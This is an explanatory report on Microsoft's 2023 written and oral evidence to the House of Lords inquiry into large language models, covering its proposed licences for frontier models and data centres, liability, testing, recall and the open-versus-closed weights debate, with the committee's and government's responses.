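# Microsoft's 2023 Evidence to the House of Lords Inquiry on Large Language Models

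## What was the inquiry, and what evidence did Microsoft give it?

In July 2023 the Communications and Digital Committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the UK Parliament, opened an inquiry into large language models (LLMs), the type of artificial intelligence behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Microsoft, which sold products built on LLMs and had invested heavily in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, sent a written submission. On 14 November 2023 Owen Larter, Microsoft's director of responsible AI public policy, answered the committee's questions in public. The committee published its conclusions in *Large language models and generative AI* (HL Paper 54) on 2 February 2024.

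### The committee and its remit

A Lords select committee examines a subject, questions witnesses and publishes recommendations. It cannot pass laws or make ministers act, so its influence comes from publicity and from the government's practice of replying in writing. The House appoints this committee each session to consider the media, digital and creative industries and to "highlight areas of concern to Parliament and the public".

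The government responded to the committee's report on 2 May 2024, three months after its publication, according to UK Parliament's *Large language models*, the official list of the inquiry's publications. The committee's chair, the Conservative peer Baroness Stowell of Beeston, wrote back the same day. She criticised the government's "reticence to take meaningful action", according to an extract from her letter in the House of Lords' *Lords communications committee publishes government response to large language model report*. The House debated the report on 21 November 2024. Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024) records the motion as one to "take note" of the report, which lets members discuss it without deciding anything.

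The inquiry opened on 7 July 2023, and written evidence was due by 5 September. The committee held thirteen public sessions from 12 September to 28 November, when Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, appeared. It heard 41 expert witnesses and reviewed over 900 pages of written evidence. It also met small businesses and visited Google and University College London. Michael Wooldridge, a professor of computer science at Oxford, advised the committee throughout.

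The inquiry's central question was what needed to happen over the next one to three years for the UK to respond to the opportunities and risks of LLMs. At the first hearing, according to the UK Parliament transcript, the chair said that AI was a massive topic and that the committee had settled on LLMs partly because ChatGPT had brought them to public attention. The call for evidence contained six questions, which covered the likely development of the models, their opportunities and risks, the adequacy of the government's plans, the expertise of regulators, the options for intervention, and how the UK's approach compared with those of the EU, the US and China. One sub-question was about the spread of open-source models. None of the questions covered copyright, which later filled a whole chapter of the committee's report. The call for evidence mentioned the subject only in a background remark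 that rights over training data were uncertain.

The AI White Paper of March 2023 set out these plans. It left existing regulators to oversee AI in their own sectors and gave them five non-statutory principles to take into account, including safety, transparency and fairness.

The committee supported this general approach, but its main complaint was that ministers had "pivoted too far towards a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety". It traced the change through government announcements. In March and April 2023 ministers presented a new £100 million taskforce as a way to build British capability in the technology. In June the prime minister announced a global summit on AI safety, and in July the government disbanded the AI Council, which had provided expert advice since 2019. The committee feared that the UK would fall behind competitors and come to depend on overseas firms. It wanted more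 attention to both commercial opportunity and near-term harms such as cyber attacks and disinformation. It thought a catastrophe, defined as more than 1,000 UK deaths and tens of billions in financial damage, was unlikely within three years but impossible to rule out, and it called for mandatory safety tests of high-risk models. It thought fears for human life as a whole were exaggerated.

### Models, weights and release

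An LLM learns relationships between pieces of data, mostly words, and uses them to predict what comes next in a sequence. A developer first gathers a very large amount of text, often with web crawlers, programs that automatically collect text from websites. In pre-training, software runs this text through the model and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The developer may then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, higher-quality dataset so that it does a particular job well. The finished model can write, summarise, translate and produce computer code. It generates plausible text with no built-in check against the facts, so it sometimes gives invented answers that sound right, known as hallucinations.

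Much of the argument at the inquiry was about who should hold a model's weights. Anyone with a copy of them can run the model on their own machines and alter it with further training, and the original developer has no reliable way to take it back. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own or a partner's servers and offers the model only as a service. Customers send in text and receive text in return, and the developer can change or withdraw the model.

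Several forms of release fall between those extremes. The committee reproduced a scale by Irene Solaiman, head of global policy at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Google's PaLM was at the closed end, for internal research only. OpenAI's GPT-3 was more open, because outsiders could use it through a cloud service. Meta's OPT was downloadable, and BLOOM, from the research project BigScience, was fully open. Developers at the open end may publish their code and training data as well as the weights. The committee used the term "open access" because "open source" is a disputed term.

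The transcript of Microsoft's hearing, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models* (2023), includes an example of what releasing a model makes possible. Rob Sherman, a vice president for policy at Meta, said that his company's first LLaMA model had required very significant computing capacity. After Meta released it, outside developers got it to run on a laptop.

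Witnesses also often spoke of "frontier" models. The committee used the term for general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced capabilities at the time. That definition changes as the technology advances, so it gives a regulator no fixed threshold to enforce. Sherman told members that "nobody can agree on what it is or is not", and Larter used the word mainly for the next generation of models, which would be more capable than any then on sale.

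### The written submission

Microsoft's written evidence has the reference number LLM0087. The committee's witness list gives its author only as "Microsoft", while many other entries name a person and their post. The number is lower than LLM0099, a joint submission from the Bank of England and the Prudential Regulation Authority whose letter to the chair is dated 5 October 2023. This is consistent with Microsoft submitting its evidence around the September deadline.

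The first three chapters of the report cite the submission in six footnotes. Two support the explanations that training adjusts a model's weights and that developers of closed models tend to publish less about their methods and data. Another supports a list of LLMs' known weaknesses: they hallucinate, show bias, repeat private data, struggle with multi-step tasks and work in ways that are hard to explain. A fourth supports the statement that the most advanced closed models come from a small number of laboratories, "such as OpenAI (backed by Microsoft)".

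The remaining two concern policy. In one, the committee cited Microsoft for its view that the UK should support responsible innovation and not stifle it. The same footnote lists Google, Meta, the Oxford Internet Institute and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. These organisations disagreed about much else, so the citation is little evidence of what Microsoft in particular wanted. The other is more informative, because the committee named Microsoft and Google in its main text as companies that generally favoured open models but wanted more guardrails on powerful ones.

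In all six places, the committee cited at least one other source alongside Microsoft. None of the six passages deals with licensing or copyright, but Larter set out Microsoft's position on both at the hearing. Some of what the committee attributed to Microsoft came from Larter's oral evidence rather than the submission, including the belief that LLMs would help "address major societal challenges".

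### The hearing of 14 November 2023

Larter described his job as global. He told governments what Microsoft had learned from its internal programme for finding and reducing the risks of AI. He was therefore a policy representative, not a researcher, and his answers are best read as statements of Microsoft's position.

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee had spent part of the previous week on open and closed models. According to the committee, the chair hoped to use that session to understand the concerns of open-source proponents, and the witnesses included Hugging Face and Mozilla.ai. Meta and Microsoft then gave evidence together. Meta had released the weights of its LLaMA models, while Microsoft's most important partner sold closed models. The chair introduced Meta and Microsoft as two big technology firms with different business models and perhaps different views on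 regulation, and said she hoped to hear the differences.

Two weeks before the session, the government had held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where states and companies discussed the risks of the most capable models. It had also just turned its Frontier AI Taskforce into an AI Safety Institute. Both witnesses praised the summit. Larter called the institute an important step forward and wanted the UK to help build a "globally coherent" system of AI rules, as it had in financial services. His emphasis on future frontier models matched the government's priorities that autumn, which the committee criticised the following February.

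Members asked questions 73 to 82 of the inquiry's 145. After the introductions they asked about the next few years of development, then about open and closed models, regulation and legal liability, and at some length about copyright. Larter's opening answers were mostly about benefits. He expected models to handle images and sound as well as text, and he described Microsoft's "copilots", assistants built into products such as PowerPoint. He said that software engineers using the coding version had already seen productivity rise by 50%, and that Microsoft's Cambridge laboratory was working with the NHS on AI that did preparatory work for radiotherapy. He also conceded that methods for testing the safety of highly capable models still had to mature, noting that the transformer, the design underlying LLMs, dated only from 2017.

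At the end of the session, the chair announced that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the German company Aleph Alpha would appear the following week, but OpenAI did not. UK Parliament's session list for 21 November has Zoubin Ghahramani of Google DeepMind and Jonas Andrulis of Aleph Alpha, and the report's appendix credits OpenAI with written evidence only (LLM0113). Members who wanted to question OpenAI's approach in public could therefore only question Microsoft, its largest backer. Anthropic, the third laboratory that the committee named as a source of the most advanced closed models, is not among the witnesses at all.

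### What Microsoft stood to gain or lose

Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and announced a further investment, reportedly worth up to $10 billion, in early 2023. Those figures come from ICCL's *Submission to European Commission on Microsoft-OpenAI “partnership” merger inquiry* (2024), a filing by civil society groups that wanted competition authorities to investigate the relationship. In its *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023), a separate paper for the government, Microsoft said it worked closely with OpenAI on frontier models and that OpenAI was developing the new ones on the supercomputers of Azure, Microsoft's cloud business.

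Microsoft had a stake at every level of the industry: the data centres, the models that ran in them through OpenAI, and applications such as Bing Chat and the copilots. Restrictions on releasing the weights of powerful models would have affected Meta more than OpenAI, which sold access to its models and kept their weights private. A duty to pay for training text would have raised the cost of the models that Microsoft's own products relied on. The licences that Larter proposed for frontier developers and data-centre operators would have applied to Microsoft too, but a company of its size could afford the expense more easily than a newcomer.

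Other parts of Microsoft's business gave it reasons to support open models. A cloud provider can earn money from open models as well as closed ones, since customers need computers to run either. ITPro's *Microsoft believes the UK can become a "global leader in AI"* reported that Microsoft planned to spend £2.5 billion over three years on AI data centres in the UK, with more than 20,000 advanced chips by 2026. Microsoft also owned GitHub, where programmers store and share large amounts of open-source code, and sold them a coding assistant there. A broad attack on open software would have hurt that business. Larter told members that Microsoft had long supported open source, and more strongly than people sometimes realised.

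The chair's last question touched on these interests. She said that both witnesses, in describing Britain's opportunities, had talked mostly about using AI and hardly at all about building it, and she asked about British companies that might become "competition to either of you". Larter replied that there was huge opportunity on both sides, and cited Microsoft's own research laboratory in Cambridge.

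The Competition and Markets Authority has since begun investigating the business software through which Microsoft sells much of its AI, including how the company bundles its products. The business minister Kate Dearden (2026) confirmed the investigation in *Microsoft*, a written parliamentary answer of 4 June.

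## How did Microsoft want the most capable models regulated?

Microsoft wanted two new licences, one that companies would need before developing the most capable models and one that they would need before running the data centres behind them. It thought existing law was enough for most other uses of AI. Larter set out the scheme at question 76, when Baroness Harding of Winscombe asked him what regulation he had in mind.

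### Three layers and two licences

Larter divided the industry into three layers and told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that the law should follow the same divisions. At the top are applications, the products that people use, such as Bing Chat or a system that helps decide who gets a loan. Below them are the models, and below the models are the data centres.

Existing regulators would apply existing law to applications, each in its own sector. Larter wanted stronger safeguards where the stakes were higher. A system that recommends music would need few, while one that decides on a loan or a university place would need thorough testing for that use.

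At the model layer, only models "beyond the capabilities of today's models" that might pose serious risks would need a licence. The developer would have to show that it had tested the model before release, partly by red teaming (trying to make it fail or do harm), and had dealt with the risks it found. It would also have to protect the model against theft and share information with governments. Companies operating the supercomputers that train and run these models would need a separate licence, and Larter stressed security for these operators.

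Microsoft wanted globally coherent rules, and its president, Brad Smith, had used an example from aviation to explain this to the US Senate. In *Developing and deploying AI responsibly*, Smith (2023) pointed out that common safety standards let an aircraft fly from Brussels to New York without a refit. He likewise wanted an AI system judged safe in one country to qualify as safe in another.

### Where the proposal came from

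Larter was repeating a position that Microsoft had published in the US six months earlier. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked Congress to create a licensing regime for the most capable models. Microsoft endorsed the idea the following week. Microsoft's *Governing AI*, a policy paper dated 25 May 2023, contains five proposals:

1. Build on government safety frameworks.
2. Require "safety brakes", a means of switching the system off, in AI that controls critical infrastructure such as electricity grids.
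3. Base the law on the layers of the technology.
4. Promote transparency and give academics and non-profits access to AI.
5. Form public-private partnerships to deal with AI's effects on society.

The licences are mainly part of the third proposal, although the second would also restrict AI that runs critical infrastructure to licensed data centres. Microsoft wanted a new regulator to issue and oversee the licences. Fortune's *Microsoft president says the U.S. must create an A.I. regulatory agency* (2023) quoted Smith saying the new rules would be "best implemented by a new government agency".

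Smith repeated the request to a Senate subcommittee on 12 September, a week after the Lords' deadline for written evidence. He supported a plan by Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley for licences under an independent oversight body, and argued that the risks were too important to leave to self-regulation. He added that legislators still had to consider the effect on open-source models.

Microsoft then adapted *Governing AI* for the UK. In that edition, it welcomed the government's plan to rely on sector regulators for applications, and asked for further rules on highly capable models and the data centres that make them possible. Its position on applications fitted the White Paper well, but its requests on models and data centres fitted badly. The White Paper had ruled out a new overarching AI regulator, and a general-purpose model belongs to no single sector, so no existing regulator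 was an obvious choice to license one. Larter did not tell the committee who should license these models.

Microsoft also could not yet say which models would need a licence. The simplest measure was the amount of computing used in training, which a regulator can count. Microsoft considered it imperfect and unlikely to last, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computing. It preferred to define these models by their dangerous capabilities, but that needed more research, so it proposed to start with computing and switch to capabilities "in short order". The committee later came to a similar view. It found that none of size, computing, cost or capability predicted risk perfectly, and thought capability was probably the most important and the hardest to measure.

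Sherman complained that nobody could agree on what "frontier" meant. This disagreement was therefore a serious problem for a licensing scheme, since a company must know in advance whether it needs permission. Larter's dividing line, the capabilities of 2023's models, would have dated quickly. Many models now exceed GPT-4, the best-known model of that year, and anyone can download some of them. A threshold fixed at that level would cover far more than the "small number" of models Microsoft had in mind.

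### A bank loan under the scheme

Suppose a developer trains a model more capable than any before it, and a British bank uses it to decide who gets a loan. Larter only outlined Microsoft's proposals, but the company's American papers contain enough detail to work out each party's obligations.

To get a licence, a data-centre operator must satisfy the regulator about its cyber security, physical security and safety design. It may also have to check who its customers are, as banks do to prevent money laundering, and report any customer whose use of computing looks like a large training run.

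The developer must choose a licensed data centre and notify the regulator before the training run. The developer then assesses the model for dangerous capabilities, has experts inside and outside the company test it, and passes several checkpoints before release. It continues to monitor the model after release.

The bank needs no licence, but it must obey the same discrimination law as it would with a human loan officer. Microsoft gave nearly the same example, saying that a bank may not refuse a mortgage because of race or gender and cannot escape liability by blaming a machine. The bank would also have to test the system on its own lending, because some harms appear only in a particular use. In the UK it would answer to the Financial Conduct Authority for its treatment of customers, to the Equality and Human Rights Commission for discrimination, and to the Information Commissioner's Office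 for its handling of personal data.

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee wrote to ten regulators about their staff and found that these three bodies were very unequally prepared. The financial regulator had more than 75 data scientists. The information regulator had nine people working on AI governance. The equality regulator had no AI governance specialists, no data scientists and too little money to pursue legal remedies. If the bank's system unfairly turned down applicants from ethnic minorities, the equality regulator would have the clearest duty to act but would be the least able to examine the system. The committee wanted the main regulators to have standard powers to demand information and audit AI, backed by meaningful sanctions.

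The two licences would do little to protect the rejected loan applicant. Their conditions mainly concern theft, dangerous capabilities and loss of control, so a developer could meet all of them and still supply a model that was biased when used for lending. Microsoft left that harm to be regulated at the top layer of its scheme, where it proposed no new law.

### Meta's objection and the audit alternative

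Sherman broadly agreed with Larter but questioned the licences. He said companies such as Microsoft and Meta could cope with advance approval, but smaller ones could not afford the overhead, so licensing would limit competition. He preferred an approach he had seen in EU proposals, in which a developer would assess its own model before release and document the result, rather than seek the government's permission. The developer would have further duties if the model crossed a set threshold.

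Harding asked whether there could be something in between, similar to company audit. The government does not approve every company's accounts, but companies have to show in a standard way that their accounts are accurate. Sherman said that this was "exactly right" and described a regulator that would check the developer's work afterwards. His version was weaker than an audit. An independent auditor examines a company's accounts before they are final, but Sherman's plan did not require anyone outside the developer to look at its assessment before the model was in use.

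The choice between licensing and self-assessment matters most when a developer and a regulator disagree about whether a model is safe. Under licensing, the developer cannot release the model until the regulator is satisfied, whereas self-assessment lets the developer release it and the regulator has to act later, perhaps after the model has caused harm.

Sherman's point about cost is weak for the very largest models. Microsoft built OpenAI a supercomputer in Iowa with more than 10,000 advanced graphics processors, and any company that can pay for such a machine can also afford a licence application. His point is stronger if the threshold is low enough to cover smaller developers, or if the process is slow.

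The concern that Microsoft's proposals would favour established companies is strongest for the data-centre licence. Microsoft wrote that developers could choose among several licensed suppliers, or build their own facilities if they met the standards. But requiring every frontier developer to use a licensed data centre would still favour the companies that already own large ones, including Microsoft.

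### Who is liable when something goes wrong?

Harding then asked where liability should lie, and guessed that real supply chains would be more complicated than Larter's three layers. Sherman said there should be responsibility at every level, with the developer responsible for its training data and for describing the model's abilities honestly. A company that builds a product on the model would be responsible for whether it suits the purpose, much as in ordinary product liability, and users would be responsible for their own irresponsible use.

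Larter agreed that responsibility should be shared along the whole chain, but put more weight on transparency. He said developers should tell customers what a model can and cannot do, and those who use it should take responsibility for how and where they use it. Neither witness explained who should pay if every company had done its part and someone was still harmed.

Microsoft said in its written evidence that developers would "not be in a position to mitigate" the risks of many later uses, because they would see little of those uses. The committee quoted Microsoft's evidence on this point.

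Customers had the opposite worry. Zoë Webster, BT's director of data and AI solutions, feared that BT would be held responsible for faults in a model without knowing what data had gone into it, how the developer had tested it or what its limits were. She said this was holding back adoption. John McDermid, a professor of safety-critical systems at the University of York, told the committee that in aviation the manufacturer is ultimately liable unless the customer has made a mistake, such as in maintenance. He did not think LLMs were directly comparable, but considered them "far too complex to transfer liability to the user".

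Both complaints apply to the bank loan. The developer knows little about the bank's lending, and the bank knows little about how the developer made the model. Microsoft's remedy was to publish notes on what its systems can do and where they should not be used. These notes help the bank, but the supplier writes them, and the bank would have no independent way to check them.

Regulators disagreed about how far their powers extended. The Information Commissioner's Office believed it could act against any company in the chain, while Ofcom, the communications regulator, focused on the services that people use. The committee concluded that developers bear some responsibility but that its extent was unclear. It asked the government to have the Law Commission, which independently reviews the law of England and Wales, examine liability along the whole chain.

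### The committee's recommendations

Sherman's worry about competition was part of a wider concern about regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the firms they govern instead of the public. The committee said it encountered this concern throughout the inquiry. Andreessen Horowitz warned against letting large AI businesses form a "government-protected cartel" based on speculative claims about risk. Neil Lawrence, the DeepMind professor of machine learning at Cambridge, spoke of "a very serious danger". Lawrence's evidence should carry more weight, because Andreessen Horowitz is a venture capital firm with money at stake in the rules for new companies. Lawrence gave his warning even though his post is named after a leading AI company.

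The committee judged the risk of regulatory capture "real and growing", though it did not accuse Microsoft of seeking it. It observed that developers on each side had formed their own group: Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic led the Frontier Model Forum, while Meta and IBM backed the AI Alliance. It also said capture could happen less deliberately, when officials who lack technical knowledge come to depend on a few companies for advice. It suggested that the government measure how new policies affect competition, have outsiders challenge its plans, train officials better and consult publicly on proposed technical standards.

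The committee took no position on licensing. It described Larter as advocating "tiered regulation" but did not mention that two of his tiers involved licences. It later cited his answer and Microsoft's written evidence as an example of large technology companies calling for more testing. It also advised against extensive legislation aimed only at LLMs, because the technology was too new and the risk of stifling innovation too great.

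The committee did, however, recommend measures that would achieve much of what a model licence would have. It wanted mandatory safety tests for "high-risk high-impact" models, and developers would have to share the results with the government. It doubted that voluntary promises would last. That November, OpenAI's board had dismissed Altman and taken him back within days, which showed how quickly the leaders who make such promises can change. Britain also had no testing agreements with Chinese firms. The committee therefore called for powers to make developers follow safety recommendations, suspend a model's release, and order the recall of a dangerous model.

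Under the committee's plan, a developer could release a model unless the government stopped it, while Microsoft's plan required government approval first. The committee's version burdens newcomers less, but it depends on officials noticing a problem in time. The committee wanted the AI Safety Institute to develop the tests with industry, regulators and civil society, and warned that the tests must not become a barrier to the market.

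The committee also supported an idea close to Harding's. It urged the government and regulators to develop accredited standards for LLMs and common auditing methods, and it thought accredited private auditors could do the audits, as they do in finance. Public bodies would then require high standards from companies bidding for relevant contracts. Smith had suggested something similar to the Senate for American government contracts.

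### The government's reply and later law

The government agreed with much of the analysis but postponed the decisions. In a reply signed on 17 April 2024, the science secretary, Michelle Donelan (2024), accepted that AI would eventually require legislation in every country and that the most capable systems would need some binding rules, but said that the government would not "rush to regulate" before it understood the risks. She did not promise mandatory tests or powers to suspend or recall a model. On regulatory capture, she addressed conflicts of interest among staff joining the AI Safety Institute's research unit but did not mention outside challenge to policy.

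Donelan went furthest on liability. She wrote that early findings showed businesses using AI could be "on the hook" for risks that arose during a model's development and that they could not fully understand or reduce. It could also be hard to hold developers to account under existing law. This supported BT's complaint more than Microsoft's position. The government was engaging legal experts to review the question, but she did not refer it to the Law Commission. She preferred to let industry lead on standards. She promised an update on developers' responsibilities by the end of the year, but her party lost the general election in July.

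In the King's Speech that month, the new Labour government said it would seek to legislate on the developers of the most powerful models. It had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025.

The US has come closer to licensing, although not in the form that Microsoft proposed. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and it expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. That same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of another model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. Larter's licence would have had stated conditions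 that a developer could prepare to meet, whereas US officials would not disclose how their arrangement works, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

American states have chosen an approach nearer to Sherman's. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents since January 2026, and New York will do the same from January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Neither state requires developers to obtain a licence before release. Illinois has gone further, towards the model Harding suggested, by requiring large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

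## What did Microsoft say about safety and open models?

Microsoft told the committee that methods for testing powerful models had not yet caught up with the models. It supported open models in general but doubted that developers should release the weights of the most capable future models. These positions are connected because, if testing misses a dangerous fault, a developer can still correct a model on its own servers but not the copies that other people have downloaded.

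### Testing and false answers

In the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) of 14 November, Larter asked how developers could test highly capable models well enough to be confident of finding the risks. He expected the methods to mature over the next 12 months and beyond. Microsoft had already put one such model, GPT-4, into public use through Bing Chat while the testing methods were still immature. The immature methods were also a problem for the licences he proposed, because a regulator can require thorough testing only if adequate tests exist.

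Lord Kamall asked what the companies could do about hallucinations. He feared that they would simply add disclaimers and that people would believe the answers anyway. Sherman said that companies could choose training data carefully, train the model further in how to behave, and filter its output. Larter said that hallucinations had already improved over the past year and would keep improving, but he gave no figures. He also mentioned the transparency notes that Microsoft publishes on its systems' limits. Microsoft writes these mainly for businesses that build on its services, so they are little help to the chatbot users Kamall was worried about.

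The safety policies that Microsoft (2023) had sent the government in October contain a better answer. One of the company's measures was "groundedness", the extent to which a source text supports a model's answer. A summary of a contract, for example, scores badly if it includes a clause that is not in the contract, even if the added statement is true. The measure therefore detects invented content but not errors in the source. For Bing Chat, Microsoft also added links to source websites and limited the length of conversations, because the chatbot tended to drift in long ones.

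Baroness Harding asked whether frontier models were making misinformation worse. Larter talked about labelling in response. Microsoft had founded a coalition with the BBC, Adobe and others whose technical standard attaches a sealed record of origin to an image or recording. People with the right software can then see that AI made the file. These labels help honest publishers, but a propagandist can use software that doesn't add them. Microsoft was also investigating fingerprinting as another possible way to identify AI-made images.

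### The joint review with OpenAI

Microsoft's policies also described how it decided whether to release a model. Microsoft and OpenAI had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021, and they had agreed on levels of capability that would trigger a review. When a new model reached one of these levels, staff from both companies prepared a file on its risks, including results from adversarial tests and, where appropriate, tests by outsiders. The board examined the file before the model was first released or used in a product. Microsoft then separately reviewed the finished product, and during this review it could add filters and measure their effect. GPT-4 was one of the models that had gone through this process.

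This process gave people inside the companies a set point at which to object, and the second review could find faults that appeared only in the product. But Microsoft did not disclose the capability levels or give an example of a model that the board had rejected or delayed. The two companies set the thresholds, prepared the evidence and made the decision, and both stood to earn money from a release. Ian Hogarth, the chair of the government's Frontier AI Taskforce, had described this problem at the inquiry's first hearing, saying that AI companies were making an earnest attempt to "mark their own homework" and that this could not continue with such a powerful technology (House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 12 September 2023).

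Microsoft said it was building up its capacity to have independent experts test new, highly capable models it might train itself, including for biological and cyber security risks.

### Can a company recall an unsafe model?

The chair asked whether a company could stop the use of a model that turned out to be unsafe, or recall it like any other product. Sherman said it depended on the technology and how people were using it. He then talked about assessing models before release, the guide Meta had published for companies building on LLaMA, and the terms of its licences, none of which withdraws a model already in circulation.

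The chair, short of time, asked to move on unless Larter had something "really exciting" to add that differed from Sherman's answer. He said "Please", and she changed the subject. PC Gamer reported that day that Larter "did not respond at all", though it acknowledged that time was short. This description is accurate but a little harsh, since the chair had invited him to pass. He also had little reason to avoid the question, because the answer favours the closed models that Microsoft's partner sold.

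If the provider of a hosted model finds a fault, it can block certain requests, return to an earlier version or switch off the service for everyone. A developer that has published a model's weights can only remove them from its website and withdraw the licence. Existing copies will still run, and their owners can pass them on.

Microsoft's cloud business hosted Meta's Llama 2 with a filter for harmful content switched on by default. Microsoft could tighten that filter or stop offering Llama 2, but neither step would affect someone who had downloaded the weights to their own machine.

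A developer can recall a closed model only while its weights remain secret, which is one reason Larter emphasized security so much. If a foreign intelligence service steals the weights, the developer is in the same position as if it had published them. Similarly, the committee's proposed power to order a recall could stop further official distribution of an open model but not the use of existing copies.

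### The argument against releasing the most capable models

The Bishop of Leeds asked both witnesses whether open or closed models offered the better balance between innovation and risk. Larter's answers, together with Microsoft's written evidence, amount to this argument:

1. Openness is generally good. It encourages experiment, and Microsoft publishes some models of its own.
2. Future frontier models may be able to help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon.
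3. Some people would use them for such purposes, and others would cause harm by accident.
4. It may therefore be wrong to release the weights of those models.

In its submission, Microsoft warned that not everyone using AI had good intentions and wanted protection against both deliberate misuse and unintended harm, according to International Business Times UK's *House of Lords Report Urges UK Government to Reevaluate AI Safety Focus*. Larter became firmer during the hearing. He first said developers should "think very carefully" about releasing such models, and by the end he said that doing so "may likely not be appropriate".

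The argument is modest because it does not apply to any model of 2023. Larter said only that the next generation might have these abilities and offered no evidence that it would, so his conclusion depends on tests he had just described as immature. The argument also assumes that other developers will hold back, since Microsoft's caution protects nobody if a competitor publishes an equally capable model. Larter's answer was consistent regulation across countries, which in practice would have to include China.

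Hogarth gave the best evidence for Microsoft's side. He told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that criminals had adapted open image generators to produce child sexual abuse material. This harm had already happened, whereas Larter was talking about future harms. Hogarth thought a closed system gave a government "something closer to an off switch", and noted that biologists do not open their most dangerous virus research to everyone. But he also worried about closed models, because outsiders did not know what data GPT-4 was trained on, and a government that relied on such a model would have to send sensitive data to a private company.

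### Access, scrutiny and market power

Sherman first replied that very few companies could take part if every user of this technology needed a large data centre. He also argued that openness improves security because many outsiders look for faults, and that it has done so for much of the software that runs the internet.

The comparison with software is only partly convincing. A programmer can read open-source code, find the faulty line and publish a correction, but nobody can read a model's weights that way, and a correction does not reach people who prefer the old version. Still, outsiders can test an open model much more freely than one available only through a company's service.

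Ben Brooks, head of public policy at Stability AI, a British developer of open models, told the first hearing that GPT-4 had cost about $100 million to develop, which few businesses could afford. He said his company had adapted Llama 2 within days of Meta releasing it, and that people had downloaded the adapted model about 300,000 times in a month. A hospital or bank could run an open model on its own computers, he added, inspect it before use and keep its data in-house. Brooks had a commercial interest in this argument, but he conceded that several organisations may work on an open model before it reaches the public, and that it can be unclear which of them should deal with a given risk.

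Neil Lawrence, the Cambridge professor, was more concerned about market power. He recalled that open-source software had allowed Google to compete with Microsoft in the early days of the internet. He thought large technology companies now wanted closed systems because "they do not want to be disrupted", and he feared "autocracy by the back door" if they alone controlled AI. Lawrence accepted that the security worries were serious, and compared them with the British government's early internet debate over whether the public should have strong encryption tools. Supporters had argued that online commerce would be impossible without them.

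These replies show that keeping models closed has drawbacks, but they do not refute Microsoft's claim about weapons, because a model that helps small businesses may also help a terrorist. The witnesses' views on the most capable models were fairly close. Brooks expected that developers would have to evaluate such models rigorously before release. Sherman said that Meta was "not dogmatic" and had already withheld a system for generating voices. The witnesses still disagreed about how dangerous a model had to be before its developer should keep it closed, and about who should decide.

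Near the end of the November session, the chair said that both companies seemed to want a "mixed economy" of open and closed models, and asked whether their positions had shifted. Sherman denied a shift and suggested thinking of release as a continuum. Larter accepted the chair's description of a mix and repeated his exception for highly capable models.

### The committee's verdict and the government's reply

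The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee declined to choose between open and closed models. It concluded that releasing models without guardrails might pose credible risks, while a market dominated by closed models would concentrate power and leave users dependent on a few suppliers. Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, had taken very nearly the same position as Larter, telling members that he would strongly favour open models if they could be frozen at their current level, but that he worried about the next generation.

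The committee wanted both kinds partly for economic reasons. It cited an estimate from the research group Epoch that training a leading model could soon cost between $600 million and $3 billion. Britain had about 3,170 AI companies, 60% of them micro-businesses. Most could build on an open model but could never afford to train a leading one. Google DeepMind and perhaps a few others could compete at the frontier.

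The House of Lords committee recommended that the government make market competition an explicit policy objective and keep competition in these models under close review with the Competition and Markets Authority. It also said new rules should not "stifle low-risk open access model providers". It did not ask for the same protection for open models that might be dangerous, which leaves room for Microsoft's exception. The committee thus accepted Microsoft's concern about security without accepting that closed models were better in general.

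Donelan agreed that open-source AI would help competition and innovation, and said the government was working closely with open-source developers. She said any future measures against the risks of highly capable models would be "nuanced, targeted" and designed to do as little damage as possible to useful open projects. She pointed to a bill that would strengthen the Competition and Markets Authority, but did not adopt the explicit competition objective. The chair asked for it again in a letter of May 2024. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee announced that the chair wanted competition "embedded within the design and review process" for new AI policies and standards. This would make officials consider competition before writing a rule, whereas a stronger regulator can act against a company that abuses its position.

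### Microsoft's position after the inquiry

Less than two months after the committee's report, Microsoft (2024) set out its views on open models in more detail in a comment to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency. It asked officials to distinguish how many people can obtain a model from what its licence allows them to do with it. A rule meant to stop dangerous models from spreading should concern access, since a restrictive licence will not stop a criminal who has the weights.

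Microsoft also wanted regulators to consider marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what people can already do by other means. If a model's advice on poisons is no better than a web search, releasing it widely adds little danger. Where the danger is uncertain, a developer could release the model in phases and watch for problems, because it could not "take back" weights once they were widely available. Phased release reduces the risk of a surprise but does not remove it, because some misuse, such as training away a model's safeguards, becomes possible only when people have the weights.

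The comment went further than Larter had on the gravest risks. Microsoft thought that if a highly capable model could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, the harm might be so great that the rules should not depend on how widely the developer distributed the model. The ability itself could trigger licensing or export restrictions, whether the model was open or closed. That is a fairer rule than one aimed only at open models, and it avoids the suspicion that Microsoft wanted to burden its competitors. But Microsoft warned that regulating open-source development directly would be difficult and would probably hamper research. It preferred voluntary standards and bans on harmful uses.

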